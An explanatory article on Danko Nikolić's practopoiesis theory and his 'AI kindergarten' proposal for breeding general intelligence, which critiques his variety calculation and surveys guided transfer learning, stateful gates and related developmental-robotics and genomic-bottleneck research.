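# Danko Nikolić's "AI kindergarten" proposal for general intelligence

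## Why Nikolić thinks current AI lacks a level of adaptation

The neuroscientist Danko Nikolić proposed the AI kindergarten as a way to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine about as good as a person at most cognitive tasks. People would interact with machines much as teachers do with small children, until the machines had acquired the rules for learning that evolution stored in human genes. Nikolić studied civil engineering and psychology in Zagreb and took a doctorate in psychology at the University of Oklahoma. In 1999 he joined the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt, where he recorded the activity of large groups of neurons in the visual cortex. He has since founded two companies, Robots Go Mental and Gating AI, to build AI based on biological principles, according to *On AI, Brain, and Mind Research. Q&A with Danko Nikolić*, an undated interview.

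"Intelligent robots will need to be bred and raised, not programmed," Nikolić wrote on *AI-Kindergarten*, his web page about the project. He based this view on practopoiesis, a general theory of adaptive systems that he named after the Greek words for action and making. *Practopoiesis* appeared as a preprint in 2014 and in the *Journal of Theoretical Biology* in 2015. Nikolić concluded from the theory that animals adapt at three levels and AI at only two, and that no reasonable amount of extra memory or computing power makes up for the missing level. He also offered a calculation meant to prove this, which does not work, but the theory does not depend on it.

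### Practopoiesis

Nikolić's argument starts from two theorems in cybernetics, the study of control through feedback. W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety holds that a controller needs at least as many possible states (its "variety") as the system it controls. The good regulator theorem, by Roger Conant and Ashby, holds that any successful controller must be a model of what it controls. Both theorems describe a controller that already works. In *Practopoiesis*, Nikolić (2015) asked how a controller gets its settings, and answered that a second controller, lower in the system, builds and adjusts it.

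A system of this kind has three properties. First, it consists of units that detect a condition, act on it and then register the effect, such as neurons or the machinery that switches genes on and off. Second, these units form levels, with the more basic ones lower, so genes are near the bottom and behaviour is at the top. Lower units build, adjust and nourish higher ones, which can then run alone for a while; genes build neurons, for example, but not the reverse. Third, every level receives its own feedback from the environment.

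Nikolić counts a mechanism as a level of adaptation only if it responds to feedback from outside the system. He therefore doubts that Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that fire together, adds a level by itself, because the relative timing of two neurons' signals probably carries little information about the outside world.

Feedback also has to pass through behaviour, because a new gene proves useful or harmful only after an animal has grown and acted. For example, a nutrient shortage may switch on genes that alter the animal's nervous system and lead it to different food, which ends the shortage. Lower levels shape higher ones within the animal, but higher levels influence lower ones through the outside world. Nikolić thinks this arrangement is protective, since one cold day should make an animal look for shelter without rewriting its genome for thicker fur.

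His last principle concerns knowledge, by which he means how well a component's settings fit its environment. Knowledge at a higher level is always a special case of more general knowledge at the level below. Nikolić's example is a thermostat with the rule

output = (target − input) / 3.

A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 35 degrees outputs −5. It produces this specific value by applying a general rule to the temperature it measures. Nikolić calls such a step a traverse, in which a system uses general knowledge in interaction with its environment to produce something more specific. He links the principle to inductive bias in machine learning, the built-in assumptions that make a learner favour some solutions over others. A system's most basic rules limit what it can learn.

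### From the thermostat to the species

In *Practopoiesis*, an essay with the same title as the journal paper, Nikolić (2014) ranks systems by their number of traverses. He gives a book zero, an ordinary computer one, an AI system two and a human three. The count is supposed to measure how far a system can adjust its knowledge, regardless of how much it holds.

A thermostat is a T1 system. It acts on the room but cannot change its own rule. In a note to the journal paper, Nikolić conceded that a T1 system could in theory store a response to every possible event. He ruled this out in practice because a mammal might meet too many situations for any physical store to hold.

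A T2 system has a second mechanism that rewrites the rule. In an artificial neural network, the weights of the connections turn inputs into outputs, and the learning algorithm changes the weights. Nikolić illustrated the biological version with a hypothetical neuron that keeps a connection if its own output soon removes its input, and otherwise drops the connection and tries another. Such a neuron could wire up a working reflex by trial and error, and repair it later if the muscle tired. He argued that T2 systems are limited because they can hold only one set of rules at a time. A network that learns a second set of data tends to lose what it learned from the first, a problem known as catastrophic interference. Its trainer can avoid this by mixing examples from both sets, but real-life experience seldom comes mixed in this way.

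T3 systems avoid the problem with a process between slow learning and neural activity. The lowest-level rules, which in animals lie in the genes, gradually build up a long-term store of general knowledge. When a hint arrives from the environment, a fast process uses this store to rebuild the settings that the present situation requires. The adjusted network then produces behaviour. Nikolić called the fast process anapoiesis, from the Greek for "again". A hedgehog that leaves its shelter, crosses open ground and enters a wood needs different expectations every few steps, and reactivating old ones takes less work than relearning them.

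Nikolić explained the difference between using rules and acquiring them with the Wisconsin card-sorting test, which clinicians use to assess mental flexibility. A participant sorts cards by colour, shape or number, hears only "correct" or "wrong", and has to notice when the tester changes the rule without saying so. Nikolić accepted that a T2 system can do this, because the rules are familiar and the system only has to choose among them. In his harder version the rules are arbitrary, such as that a green reference card goes with a red one, or three items go with a square. A participant must first discover these rules by trial and error and store them, and can then recall them as quickly as the familiar ones. Nikolić thought the whole sequence requires three traverses.

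Nikolić also allowed that two traverses suffice in principle for abduction, which involves guessing the best available explanation and then testing it, provided that the store of hypotheses is large enough. A T2 system, which has only two traverses, can therefore use knowledge quickly and flexibly, but in his scheme it cannot fill and revise the store from which it draws.

*Practopoiesis*, Nikolić's web page on the theory, describes the conventional view as one in which the brain reduces its errors while it learns and afterwards thinks by applying the finished mapping from inputs to outputs. Nikolić holds instead that the brain goes on reducing errors while it perceives, decides and understands, so that a thought is itself a small adaptation. He predicted that the mechanism is neural adaptation, the change in a neuron's response that sets in within about a fifth of a second when a stimulus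 persists. He also predicted that neurons learn when to adapt, and that long-term knowledge lies mainly outside the synapses, the connections between neurons. For support he pointed to findings such as people's better recall of a string of letters when it contains familiar groups like IBM and FBI, which suggests that short-term memory is rebuilt from long-term memory. Such findings are consistent with the theory but do not require it. The first open question listed in the paper is whether the brain has mechanisms by which neural adaptation can learn.

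A species makes a T4 system, because evolution changes the genes of its members. Nikolić (2016) gave the whole chain in words in the essay *Where does intelligence come from?* Evolution creates genes over immense stretches of time. Genes slowly create the mechanisms of fast adaptation during an individual's life. Those mechanisms alter nerve cells within seconds, and the altered network passes signals from the senses to the muscles almost at once. The version in symbols comes from Nikolić (2015), in *Only T3-AI can reach human-level intelligence*, which takes over the letter π from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. There π stands for a policy, a rule for choosing actions:

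πE → πG → πA → πN → U

The letters stand for evolution, genes, fast adaptation, the neural network and the *Umwelt* (surrounding world). Each arrow is a traverse. A species has all four traverses, and an individual animal has the last three. A reinforcement-learning system has two. Its learning algorithm acts on a policy, and the policy acts on the world.

Two people counting the traverses in a system might not get the same number. Nikolić compared the traverse to the bit, the unit that lets engineers compare a satellite link with a strand of DNA, but engineers can count bits without disagreeing. The journal paper presents back-propagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, as an example of a system with two traverses, yet a note in the same paper describes engineered T2 systems as rare and nearly always limited to a single variable. Nikolić also wrote that the top level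 depends on what one chooses to regard as the system. The claim that AI has two levels and animals three therefore depends partly on how one decides to count.

### Where the lowest rules could come from

If each level holds only special cases of the level below, the lowest rules limit everything a system can learn. Nikolić therefore described the task for AI as supplying "seed-knowledge", the most general learning mechanisms, from which a machine could develop the rest. In *AI-Kindergarten*, an article for general readers, Nikolić (2016) wrote that current AI has learning rules that fit into a few equations and stores nearly all its knowledge in a "box", the trained network. In a T3 machine, learning rules would instead take up most of the memory, and the box would contain only what the machine needs at that moment. Someone has to provide such a machine with its large stock of basic rules,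 a machine genome.

*Machines that Dream* (Nikolić, 2015) argues that engineers cannot work out the rules of a machine genome themselves, because the effects of such rules are too hard to predict. Biologists can seldom tell what a given change in a DNA sequence will do to an animal. Even a system of three equations, or a single equation where time advances in steps, can behave in ways nobody can foresee without running it on a computer, and the brain may correspond to thousands or even billions of interacting equations. Trying rules at random and keeping the successful ones, as evolution does, would take too much computation. Nikolić therefore turns to the rules evolution has already found, which people carry in their genes. People cannot write these rules down, but they can show a machine which behaviour is desirable in which situation, and the machine can then search for rules that produce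 it. The kindergarten is meant to organise this transfer. Because it changes the machine genome itself, Nikolić counts it as a T4 system, with human trainers largely taking the place of natural selection.

The argument's weak step is from "unpredictable" to "impossible to write". The logistic map, Nikolić's example of a single chaotic equation, fits on one line even though its behaviour is hard to foresee. An engineer might likewise write a short learning rule without knowing what it would learn, and find out by running it. The argument holds only if good basic rules must be numerous and intricate, with no short equivalent. Nikolić does believe this, and considers it practically impossible even to list the learning mechanisms that genes encode. But the size of that list is evidence about how evolution solved the problem, and little evidence about the simplest solution. There are also alternatives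 to copying biology besides hand-written rules and blind trial. In meta-learning, for example, researchers train a system to become better at learning new tasks.

Nikolić also concluded from the same premises that an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine makes itself ever more intelligent by rewriting its own algorithms, is impossible. He compared it to a perpetual-motion machine. A system has to get its knowledge from its environment, and cannot have that knowledge before interacting with it. This seems right about where knowledge comes from, but it does not limit how fast a system can gain it. A machine that ran many experiments at once, or learned more from each, could improve quickly without violating the principle.

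### The variety argument

So far, the case for a third level rests on biology and on networks' difficulty keeping old knowledge while they learn. In the second of his 2015 papers, Nikolić tried to show by calculation that a T2 system of practical size could never reach human level. He used Ashby's law to test whether a two-level brain has as many states as an adult's life requires.

To exclude learning from the calculation, Nikolić considered H.M., a patient who could no longer form new long-term memories after surgery on both temporal lobes but could still hold a conversation, read and watch a film. If the brain is a T2 system, everything H.M. could still understand had to come from a fixed stock of knowledge in his synapses. Nikolić assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ synapses in total. He used an estimate from a study of the hippocampus of 4.6 bits per synapse, which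 allows about 24 different strengths. He multiplied 24 by 10¹⁴ to get roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁵ states.

Nikolić compared the brain's supposed limit with the number of sentences a language allows. A vocabulary of 15,000 words might contain 8,250 nouns, 3,000 verbs and 3,000 adjectives. These would form about 2 × 10¹¹ sentences of the form noun, verb, noun, which the brain could manage. Adding an adjective before each noun gives about 2 × 10¹⁸ five-word sentences, nearly a thousand times the supposed limit. Nikolić acknowledged that most of these sentences are nonsense, but concluded that a two-level brain could not even notice the difference between most pairs of them, which people do without effort.

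Nikolić argued that a third level would close the gap because the numbers of states at different levels multiply. If the fast process has 10¹² states and the part of the network it controls has 10¹⁰, together they have 10²², even with slow learning switched off. He inferred that no new algorithm or architecture could give a two-level (T2) system human-level intelligence with reasonable resources.

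Nikolić's argument wrongly assumes that a system must store one template for each input it can tell apart. A device with 64 connections, each copying one binary input to one output, gives a different output for each of 2⁶⁴ inputs. That is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, ten times the number of five-word sentences, yet the device has no learning, no second level and almost no memory. One could object that copying is not understanding, and Nikolić did restrict his count to responses informed by knowledge of the world. But his conclusion about pairs of sentences concerned only telling them apart, and 64 connections are enough for that.

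A narrower version of the argument is correct. A system that had to attach an arbitrary response to every sentence, unrelated to its responses to the others, would need a separate entry for each, and 10¹⁴ synapses could not hold them all. But a reader works out the meaning of a new sentence from its words and their order, using knowledge that also applies to countless other sentences. Nikolić's own thermostat example shows how a fixed rule can avoid this storage limit, since the thermostat applies one formula to every temperature without storing any of them.

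Several of the figures are also wrong, in most cases because the paper confuses the number of parts with the number of their combinations.

| Quantity | Nikolić's figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| States of 10¹⁴ synapses with 24 strengths each | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 24 to the power of 10¹⁴ |
| Texts that fit into a memory of one million letters | 10¹⁵⁶ | 26 to the power of 1,000,000 |
| Scenes of three objects, from 10,000 categories with 10,000 appearances each | 10⁴⁸ | 10²⁴ |
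| Scenes of four such objects | 10⁶⁴ | 10³² |

The first error is enough to defeat the argument. Each synapse can vary independently, so the numbers of possible strengths must be multiplied together, which gives a number with about 138 trillion digits. A two-level brain therefore has far more states than any of the demands in the paper require, and Ashby's law does not rule out such a brain meeting them. In the million-letter example, Nikolić swapped the base and exponent, calculating 1,000,000 to the power of 26 (10¹⁵⁶) instead of 26 to the power of 1,000,000.

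The T3 system fails the test even by the paper's own method, because its 10²² states fall short of both the 10⁴⁸ that Nikolić said vision requires for three objects and the corrected figure of 10²⁴. His estimate of the weight of a T2 brain is also wrong. He assumed that variety grows in proportion to size, so a T2 brain would have to weigh 1.5 × 10⁷ kilograms to reach 10²² states, which he said is more than the brains of all living people together. That is the weight of ten million brains, and there are several billion people. Variety also does not grow in proportion to size, because adding one binary element doubles the number of states.

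Nikolić published the 2015 argument in a journal in 2017, under the title *Why Deep Neural Nets Cannot Ever Match Biological Intelligence*. The abstract repeats the 2015 one and adds only the claim that deep neural networks with fixed architectures will not suffice and will need mechanisms that rapidly alter those architectures. The "cannot ever" in the title still rests on the comparison of varieties. Adding such mechanisms could be good engineering even if it were not necessary. Nikolić has since proposed a concrete version, components he calls stateful gates, which briefly rewire a network.

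An extra level of adaptation could be good engineering because it can save resources. Suppose a system has to handle 1,000 situations, and each needs its own setting of a million weights. Storing every setting separately takes a billion numbers. If the settings have much in common, a second mechanism could store the common part once, along with a short description of each situation, and rebuild the right setting when the system needs it. The saving comes from regularities in the world, and if the settings share nothing, the second mechanism has to hold the full billion numbers. Nikolić noted that the extra level also takes time, from a few hundred milliseconds to some seconds in human thought. A single large network might exploit the same regularities without a separate level, and language models may already have a partial substitute: in-context learning, their ability to pick up a new task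 from the input while their stored weights stay fixed. Only experiments with working systems can settle which arrangement uses fewer resources.

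## How the AI kindergarten would train machines

Nikolić's plan for filling the machine genome follows from practopoiesis. If each level of a living system applies the more general knowledge of the level below, then a person's behavior indirectly reflects what evolution stored in human genes. A toddler who turns towards a voice or copies a gesture is applying inherited rules. In *To create a strong AI, we'll have to create a gigantic AI-kindergarten*, Nikolić (2015) proposed that people could pass this knowledge on to a machine by interacting with it.

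Nobody would have to understand the learning rules for this to work. Engineers already build networks that they cannot fully explain. In *Raising Robots in AI-Kindergarten*, an undated Sapien Labs blog post, Nikolić gives the example of a network that learns to tell cars from bicycles. The engineer understands how the network learns and prepares suitable images, but does not know how the finished network tells the two apart. Nikolić argues that in a more intelligent machine the learning rules would be just as obscure, so no engineer could prepare a dataset to suit them. Kindergarten teachers do not know which algorithms children use to learn either, but children still leave kindergarten more capable than when they arrived.

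Nikolić also expects teaching to be fast, writing in 2016 that civilisation took some 20,000 years to develop but each new generation learns it in a few years of schooling and play. The comparison is encouraging, but it depends on pupils already having human learning rules, which the machines lack.

### The training procedure

Engineers would begin by writing a few fairly simple algorithms. In *Machines that Dream*, Nikolić places these at a much lower level than those of conventional AI. The simple algorithms would enable a robot to form its own learning rules rather than teach it to grasp or speak. Those rules would then produce its behaviour.

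The first lessons would be more basic than anything in a real kindergarten. A robot would learn to twitch its limbs before moving them with a purpose, and to turn its cameras towards a light. Nikolić compares this stage to the development of an embryo and a fetus. In Emerj's undated interview *Welcome to AI Kindergarten, a Path to Machine Genomes*, he suggested starting with behaviour suited to a bug or a worm. Teachers might then show a robot how to get around solid objects or look towards a noise across the room, two examples from Vice's *Kindergarten for Robots Is a Lot Like Kindergarten for Kids*.

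The teachers would follow only broad rules and otherwise react as people naturally do, without a structured dataset or fixed schedule. In *On AI, Brain, and Mind Research*, Nikolić accepts that this looks like reinforcement learning from the outside, because in both cases an agent acts, receives feedback and improves. But a robot in the kindergarten would also use the feedback to revise the way it learns.

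Each robot would have had different teachers, so the robots would meet in a virtual playroom to exchange what they had learned. They would then alternate between their teachers and the playroom. Nikolić expects that, after enough rounds, the resulting AI would combine the knowledge of all the teachers.

Most of the computing would take place while the robots "dream", Nikolić's name for the heavy computation that integrates the lessons. He uses the word because he thinks human dreams do the same with the day's experiences. According to Sapien Labs, a robot would invent events in one kind of dream to help it develop as an individual, and entire lives in another to help develop better genes. Inventing lives would help because a genome can be judged only over the life of an individual that grows from it, and living thousands of such lives with human teachers would take far too long. But an invented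 life also needs invented teachers, so the robots would need a good model of how people react before their dreams could improve the genome much.

The machines would alternate between revising the genome and developing individuals from it, using the results to guide each new revision. The stages would follow an order drawn from biology and psychology, with simple skills coming before the ones that depend on them, just as a child learns to hold a pen, then to draw a circle, and later to draw an elephant.

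This alternation is the main difference from a kindergarten for children. Children already have their learning rules in their DNA and only have to develop as individuals, while the machines would also have to develop their equivalent of DNA. Nikolić finds a closer parallel in the breeding of dogs from wolves, but breeders start with an animal whose genes already work. He compares the AI kindergarten's task to breeding bacteria to eventually produce dogs, though he expects the AI kindergarten to be more efficient than breeding.

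Nikolić imagines thousands or even millions of teachers around the world, with a similar number of robots, and wants to accelerate evolution "millions of times". If the process began at the level of bacteria, it would have to cover about 3.5 billion years of evolution. A millionfold acceleration would reduce this to 3,500 years, and fitting it into 20 years would require speeding it up 175 million times.

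Nikolić gives the figure of 20 years in Emerj, as a minimum. He argued that a baby with its learning mechanisms in place needs about 20 years to reach adult intelligence, and he did not see how machines could be quicker. This argument fits poorly with his plan, in which many robots learn at once and share what they learn. It also leaves out the time needed to create the genome. He was more hopeful when he told Vice that the kindergarten might shorten evolution's work to "several or tens of years".

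### Does development repeat evolution?

In his account for Sapien Labs, Nikolić writes that the kindergarten uses what he describes as a biological fact, that an individual's development (ontogeny) closely follows the evolution of its species (phylogeny). Biologists accept only a much weaker version of this claim.

The zoologist Ernst Haeckel made the strong version famous in the 1860s, claiming that a growing embryo passes through the adult forms of its ancestors. Biologists have since rejected this, because a human embryo never resembles an adult fish. Human and fish embryos do both have a series of ridges in the neck region, called the pharyngeal arches. Some of these develop into gill supports in fish, while in humans they become parts of the jaw, middle ear and throat.

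Karl Ernst von Baer described this pattern in 1828, decades before Haeckel. Related animals look alike as embryos and grow apart as they develop. Features common to a large group usually appear before those of a single species. Biologists still accept much of this, with two qualifications. Vertebrate eggs and first cell divisions differ a good deal, so the embryos resemble each other most some way into development. Evolution can also shift a stage earlier or later, or remove it.

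Human babies suckle months before they crawl, but animals walked on four legs long before any mammal produced milk. A curriculum designer therefore can't rely on the order in which children acquire skills to infer the order in which the genes for those skills evolved.

Most of the procedure does not depend on the claim. Any evolutionary method can alternate between changing genomes and testing individuals, and it makes sense to teach simple movements first if complex ones are made of them. But without the claim, Nikolić has no ready-made timetable for building the genome.

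### What the proposal leaves open

Nikolić's articles do not specify what a machine genome would consist of. It might be a set of equations, a computer program or a long list of numbers, and each would need a different method of improvement. The articles also do not give the rule for updating the genome. If a teacher smiles when a robot turns towards a light, the robot has to work out which of its many learning rules led to the turn, and how to change that rule without spoiling others. In the playroom, two robots with different genomes may also have no simple way to merge what they know.

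The proposal also lacks a measure of success. One natural choice would be to prefer genomes that produce individuals who need fewer lessons to learn something new. Rewarding good behaviour alone could favour genomes that produce individuals with a few fixed responses who learn nothing.

In January 2016, Nikolić referred readers to a video and a provisional patent application for details of the method. In the United States, a provisional application only reserves a filing date, and it lapses after twelve months unless the inventor files a full one. Nikolić's *AI-Kindergarten* web page still describes the method as "patent pending" but gives no application number. Web searches turn up neither a published application nor a granted patent, so it is unclear whether the provisional application lapsed.

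In May 2015 Nikolić announced a set of procedures for transferring knowledge from the human genome to a machine genome, along with a "knowledge transfer theorem" that was supposed to establish that such a transfer is possible. His web page, which also cites an article from 2017, lists a "Cybernetic-knowledge transfer theory" as "upcoming". The theorem would have to state what must be true of the teachers, the machine and the lessons for the transfer to succeed, and nobody can check those conditions until Nikolić publishes it.

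### Guided transfer learning

Guided transfer learning, a method that Nikolić and two colleagues at Robots Go Mental published in 2023, is the closest thing to a machine genome that he has built. In ordinary transfer learning, engineers train a network on a large dataset and then continue training it on a small one, so the network starts the second task with the weights it learned in the first. Guided transfer learning also carries over an estimate of how freely each weight should change.

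To obtain this estimate, engineers train copies of the network, known as scouts, on many easy tasks that resemble the final one. *Guided Transfer Learning and Learning How to Learn*, a blog post written for a course, explains the calculation. For each weight w, one takes its value before training (w_b) and after training (w_f) in every scout, and averages the squared change over all N scouts:

m_w = (1/N) × Σ (w_b − w_f)²

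Rescaling these averages to a range from 0 to 1 gives each weight a guide value, g_w. In later training, the guide value multiplies every step of gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce a network's error:

change in w = −(learning rate) × g_w × (gradient of the error with respect to w)

A weight with a guide value of 0.56 moves 56 times as far as one with a value of 0.01 if their gradients are equal. Weights that hardly changed in the scouts stay almost frozen, which makes it harder for the network to memorise chance patterns in a small dataset.

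Nikolić and his colleagues first tried the method on handwriting. They trained a simple image network on the digits 0 to 9 and gave the scouts 120 tasks, one for each possible set of three digits. The network then saw one example of each character from Omniglot, a collection of characters from 50 alphabets, and had to recognise further examples. It got about 25% right, two to three times as many as a network with ordinary pre-training.

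The blog post describes a smaller gain in a follow-up with 100 Omniglot characters, where guessing would score 1%. The network scored 16% after ordinary pre-training on 1,000 images of digits, and 20% when guide values were added. Ordinary pre-training on all 60,000 images gave 21%, so guide values made up for most of the missing data in this test. The post's author had also worked on the method's first application in biology, so the follow-up is not an independent check.

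That application was a study with NASA's Ames Research Center. In *Using Guided Transfer Learning to Predispose AI Agent to Learn Efficiently*, Li, Nikolić and colleagues (2023) tried to use the activity of a mouse's genes to predict whether the mouse had been in space. They measured this activity by RNA sequencing, which counts the RNA copies that cells make of each gene. Few mice have flown in space, and the training set contained only 12, six from a space mission and six that had stayed on the ground.

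For pre-training, the team used a public collection of more than 400,000 mouse samples from about 20,000 studies, leaving out those from single cells. The network learned to fill in hidden values among 15,117 genes. Because the samples had no labels to serve as tasks for the scouts, the team sorted them into 30 clusters of about 6,500 samples. Each scout learned to tell two randomly chosen clusters apart. The team then trained the network on the 12 mice, using samples from one leg muscle, tuned the training on a second muscle and tested the result on a third. Li and colleagues describe the three sets as coming from different missions, but their reference list assigns all three to one mission, Rodent Research-1. The test therefore shows whether the network works on a new muscle, but not whether it works on data from a new flight.

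| Network | Best accuracy during tuning | Accuracy on the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-training | 91% | 83% |
| Ordinary pre-training plus guide values | 100% | 83% |

A network without any pre-training scored 50% on the final test, no better than guessing. Pre-training helped, but guide values did not improve the final score. Their advantage during tuning was one mouse, since 91% means 11 right out of 12. The network with guide values did hold its best score more than three times as long before it began to memorise the training data. Li and colleagues pointed out that the final test, also with 12 samples, was small and left little room for improvement. Both points are fair, and they mean that the study cannot show whether guide values are useful for this kind of data.

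Like genes, guide values pass on both what earlier networks learned and information about how to learn. But they differ greatly from the machine genome of 2015, because they only speed up or slow down an existing learning algorithm, weight by weight, and cannot create a new one. The method also has no teachers, playroom or developmental stages.

Nikolić's later theoretical work also shifts away from teachers. In *Strong Machine Learning*, Nikolić (2024) distinguished "weak" learning, which improves a model by adding data or parameters, from "strong" learning, which relies on inductive biases that the machine acquired earlier. People only set the conditions under which the machine extracts these biases from data. In this scheme, evolution counts as weak learning because it took vast numbers of random trials to produce animals that learn quickly. Nikolić cited the size of human DNA, less than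 a gigabyte, as evidence that powerful biases can be compact.

Nikolić's definition of strong learning covers both guided transfer learning and ordinary pre-training, which he called by far the most popular technique of this kind. Large language models, which he cites as products of brute force, therefore use strong learning too. He warned that a bias that helps learning in one domain hinders it in others, so he proposed building many specialised modules, like the roughly 46 areas of the human cortex. He suggested that the only general algorithm might be a method for learning each module's biases.

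### Stateful gates

Guided transfer learning leaves the middle level of Nikolić's hierarchy empty, the fast process that adapts a network to the present situation. He wants to fill it with stateful gates. In *On AI, Brain, and Mind Research*, he describes a system with four levels:

1. a neural network, which processes information;
2. stateful gates, which rewire the network for about a second at a time;
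3. a learning mechanism, which trains the network;
4. a mechanism that learns inductive biases and so improves the learning mechanism.

Nikolić gives guided transfer learning as an example of the fourth level. The interview has no date, but it must be later than the method's publication in 2023.

The idea for the gates came from proteins in the membranes of neurons: metabotropic receptors and the ion channels they control through other proteins. Nikolić believes that these proteins can open and close pathways in the brain within a fraction of a second, sometimes within milliseconds, and that this is how people think, perceive and pay attention. He expects machines with gates to need far less data and energy, to keep learning without forgetting, and to cope with truly new situations.

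No published results support these expectations yet. By November 2024 Nikolić had released code that demonstrated gates on simple logical operations, but he had to work out the gates' rules by hand because he had not yet implemented learning. He explained that such networks have to build up their knowledge one step at a time. That would require software that divides tasks into steps, tracks progress, and adds neurons and gates when a network gets stuck. He called this missing set of tools an AI kindergarten.

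Nobody has published a trial of the full 2015 procedure, in which people teach robots, the robots exchange their lessons and "dream" about them, and a machine genome improves as a result.

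## Other proposals for giving machines the ability to learn

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed raising a machine like a child in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that introduced the Turing test. He estimated that about sixty programmers would need fifty years to write a program for an adult mind, and suggested writing a simpler one for a child's mind and then educating it. Other researchers have since proposed obtaining inborn knowledge automatically, or training very large models on text written by people. These proposals differ from Nikolić's in where a machine gets its learning rules, what corrects it and whether it needs a body.

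### Child machines and developmental robotics

Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages. He did not expect to find a good child machine on the first attempt, so an experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection.

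Like Turing's proposal, Nikolić's kindergarten alternates between educating individuals and improving what they inherit. But Turing expected the process to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it. Nikolić doubts that experimenters can do this, so he leaves the search for improvements to the machines.

Turing also noticed a limit on teaching by reward and punishment: each one gives the pupil at most one bit of information. He therefore wanted teachers to give instructions in a symbolic language as well. The same limit applies to the kindergarten. A teacher who gave one yes-or-no signal every ten seconds, for eight hours a day over 20 years, would send about 21 million bits, or less than 3 megabytes. The human genome holds roughly 300 times as much. Nikolić's thousands of teachers could in principle make up the difference,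 and a demonstration carries more information than a yes-or-no signal, but many signals would repeat what the robots already knew.

Turing thought a machine could be taught without legs or eyes. He cited Helen Keller, the deafblind American author, as proof that education works as long as teacher and pupil can communicate somehow. Researchers in developmental robotics, the field that took up his idea, usually hold that the machine needs a body. Juyang Weng and six colleagues set out the field's research programme in a 2001 *Science* paper, *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals*. Engineers would write a "developmental program" without knowing which tasks the robot would later face. After its "birth", the robot would learn from its own sensations and actions and from the people around it, and nobody would reprogram it for a new task. The developmental program serves the same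 purpose as Nikolić's machine genome, but engineers write it.

The proposal closest to Nikolić's in name is the "AGI Preschool", which Ben Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj described in 2009. They imagined a preschool, in a virtual world or with physical robots, where human teachers would watch AI systems play with blocks, talk and make pictures. They meant it mainly as a way to assess early systems. The designers of those systems would already have built in the ability to learn, and the preschool would show how far that ability extended.

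Curiosity can take over part of the teacher's work. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner tested this in an experiment they published in 2007. They put a Sony AIBO, a robot shaped like a small dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could hit. The robot could turn its head, hit and bite. Before each action it predicted what its sensors would register, and it then compared the prediction with the result. It preferred the kinds of action where its predictions were improving fastest:

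learning progress = average error some time ago − average error now

This measure steers a robot away from what it already predicts well, because the error can hardly fall any further, and away from pure noise, because the error never falls. The AIBO began with random movements. It then concentrated on one type of movement at a time, often without a suitable target, and finally bit the toy it could bite and hit the one it could hit. Nobody had programmed this order. The result is useful to Nikolić because he has no reliable timetable for his robots' development, and it suggests that a robot could work out part of one itself. But the designers had supplied both the movements and the rule for choosing among them, and neither changed. Curious machines are older than this experiment, and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, dates his own work on them to 1990.

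Park (2020), in *A Definition and a Test for Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, objected to raising robots with human teachers because teachers are expensive and nobody can repeat their lessons exactly. Park pointed out that a machine needed 200 years of play to master the video game StarCraft II, while a person needs a few years to turn professional. The cost might be bearable for one robot, since a thousand full-time teachers could supervise 200 years of activity in less than a year, but improving a genome means raising many generations of robots.

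Park's alternative was SEDRo, a simulated nursery covering development from the fetal stage to 12 months. When the simulated infant is thirsty, a built-in instinct makes it cry. A simulated mother brings water and says "Water!", and the infant can connect the word with the sight of the water and the relief of drinking. Simulation makes the lessons cheap and repeatable, but the mother can teach only what programmers have programmed her to teach, so she could not replace Nikolić's human teachers.

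Developmental roboticists have continued to study how language grows out of action. In January 2025, Prasanna Vijayaraghavan, Jun Tani and colleagues published a study in *Science Robotics* in which a neural network learned to connect short verb-noun commands with a simulated robot arm's visual input and movements. The network could then carry out verb-noun combinations it had never practised, and did so better when it had trained on more combinations. The study shows an individual system developing a general skill from limited experience. As in Weng's programme, engineers still supplied the architecture and the learning rule.

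### Innate knowledge from compression and search

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, shares Nikolić's view that AI lacks what evolution gave animals. In Nautilus' *Why AI Needs a Genome* (2021), he argued that most animals do well despite learning little, because their genes give them working behaviour. Bees, for example, do not have to learn how to pollinate. Zador's student Nikhil Bhattasali gave an AI system part of the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, about two dozen neurons, and the system learned to swim much faster than it did without that wiring.

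Unlike a worm's genome, the human genome is too small to hold a complete wiring diagram of the nervous system. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that listing the connections of the human cortex would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, 100,000 to a million times what the genome can hold. Genes must therefore contain compact rules for wiring. Zador, a co-author, calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck and suspects that it helps animals by forcing evolution to keep only the most useful patterns.

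To test the idea, the team used a small network as the genome of a large one. Each neuron in the large network has a label made of ones and zeros. The small network receives the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Training proceeds in a loop:

1. The large network trains briefly on its task.
2. The small network learns to reproduce the large network's weights as well as it can.
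3. The small network generates a new set of weights, and the large network starts the next round with them.

After 500 rounds on handwritten digits, a genome of 1,973 numbers could generate a network of 636,010 numbers that recognised 94% of new digits before the network itself had any training. The team also tried the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories.

| Task | Compression | Score at "birth" | Score of an ordinary network after training |
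|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network with random weights scores about 10% on either task. In the video game BeamRider, initial performance stayed nearly perfect up to about 3,500-fold compression.

Compression also removed some of the odd ways of moving, such as sliding on its back, that a simulated cheetah often learned when trained without a bottleneck. Cheetahs that started from a genome, at 4.9-fold compression, ran normally. When the team raised gravity by half, these cheetahs adapted faster than those that had inherited a full set of uncompressed weights.

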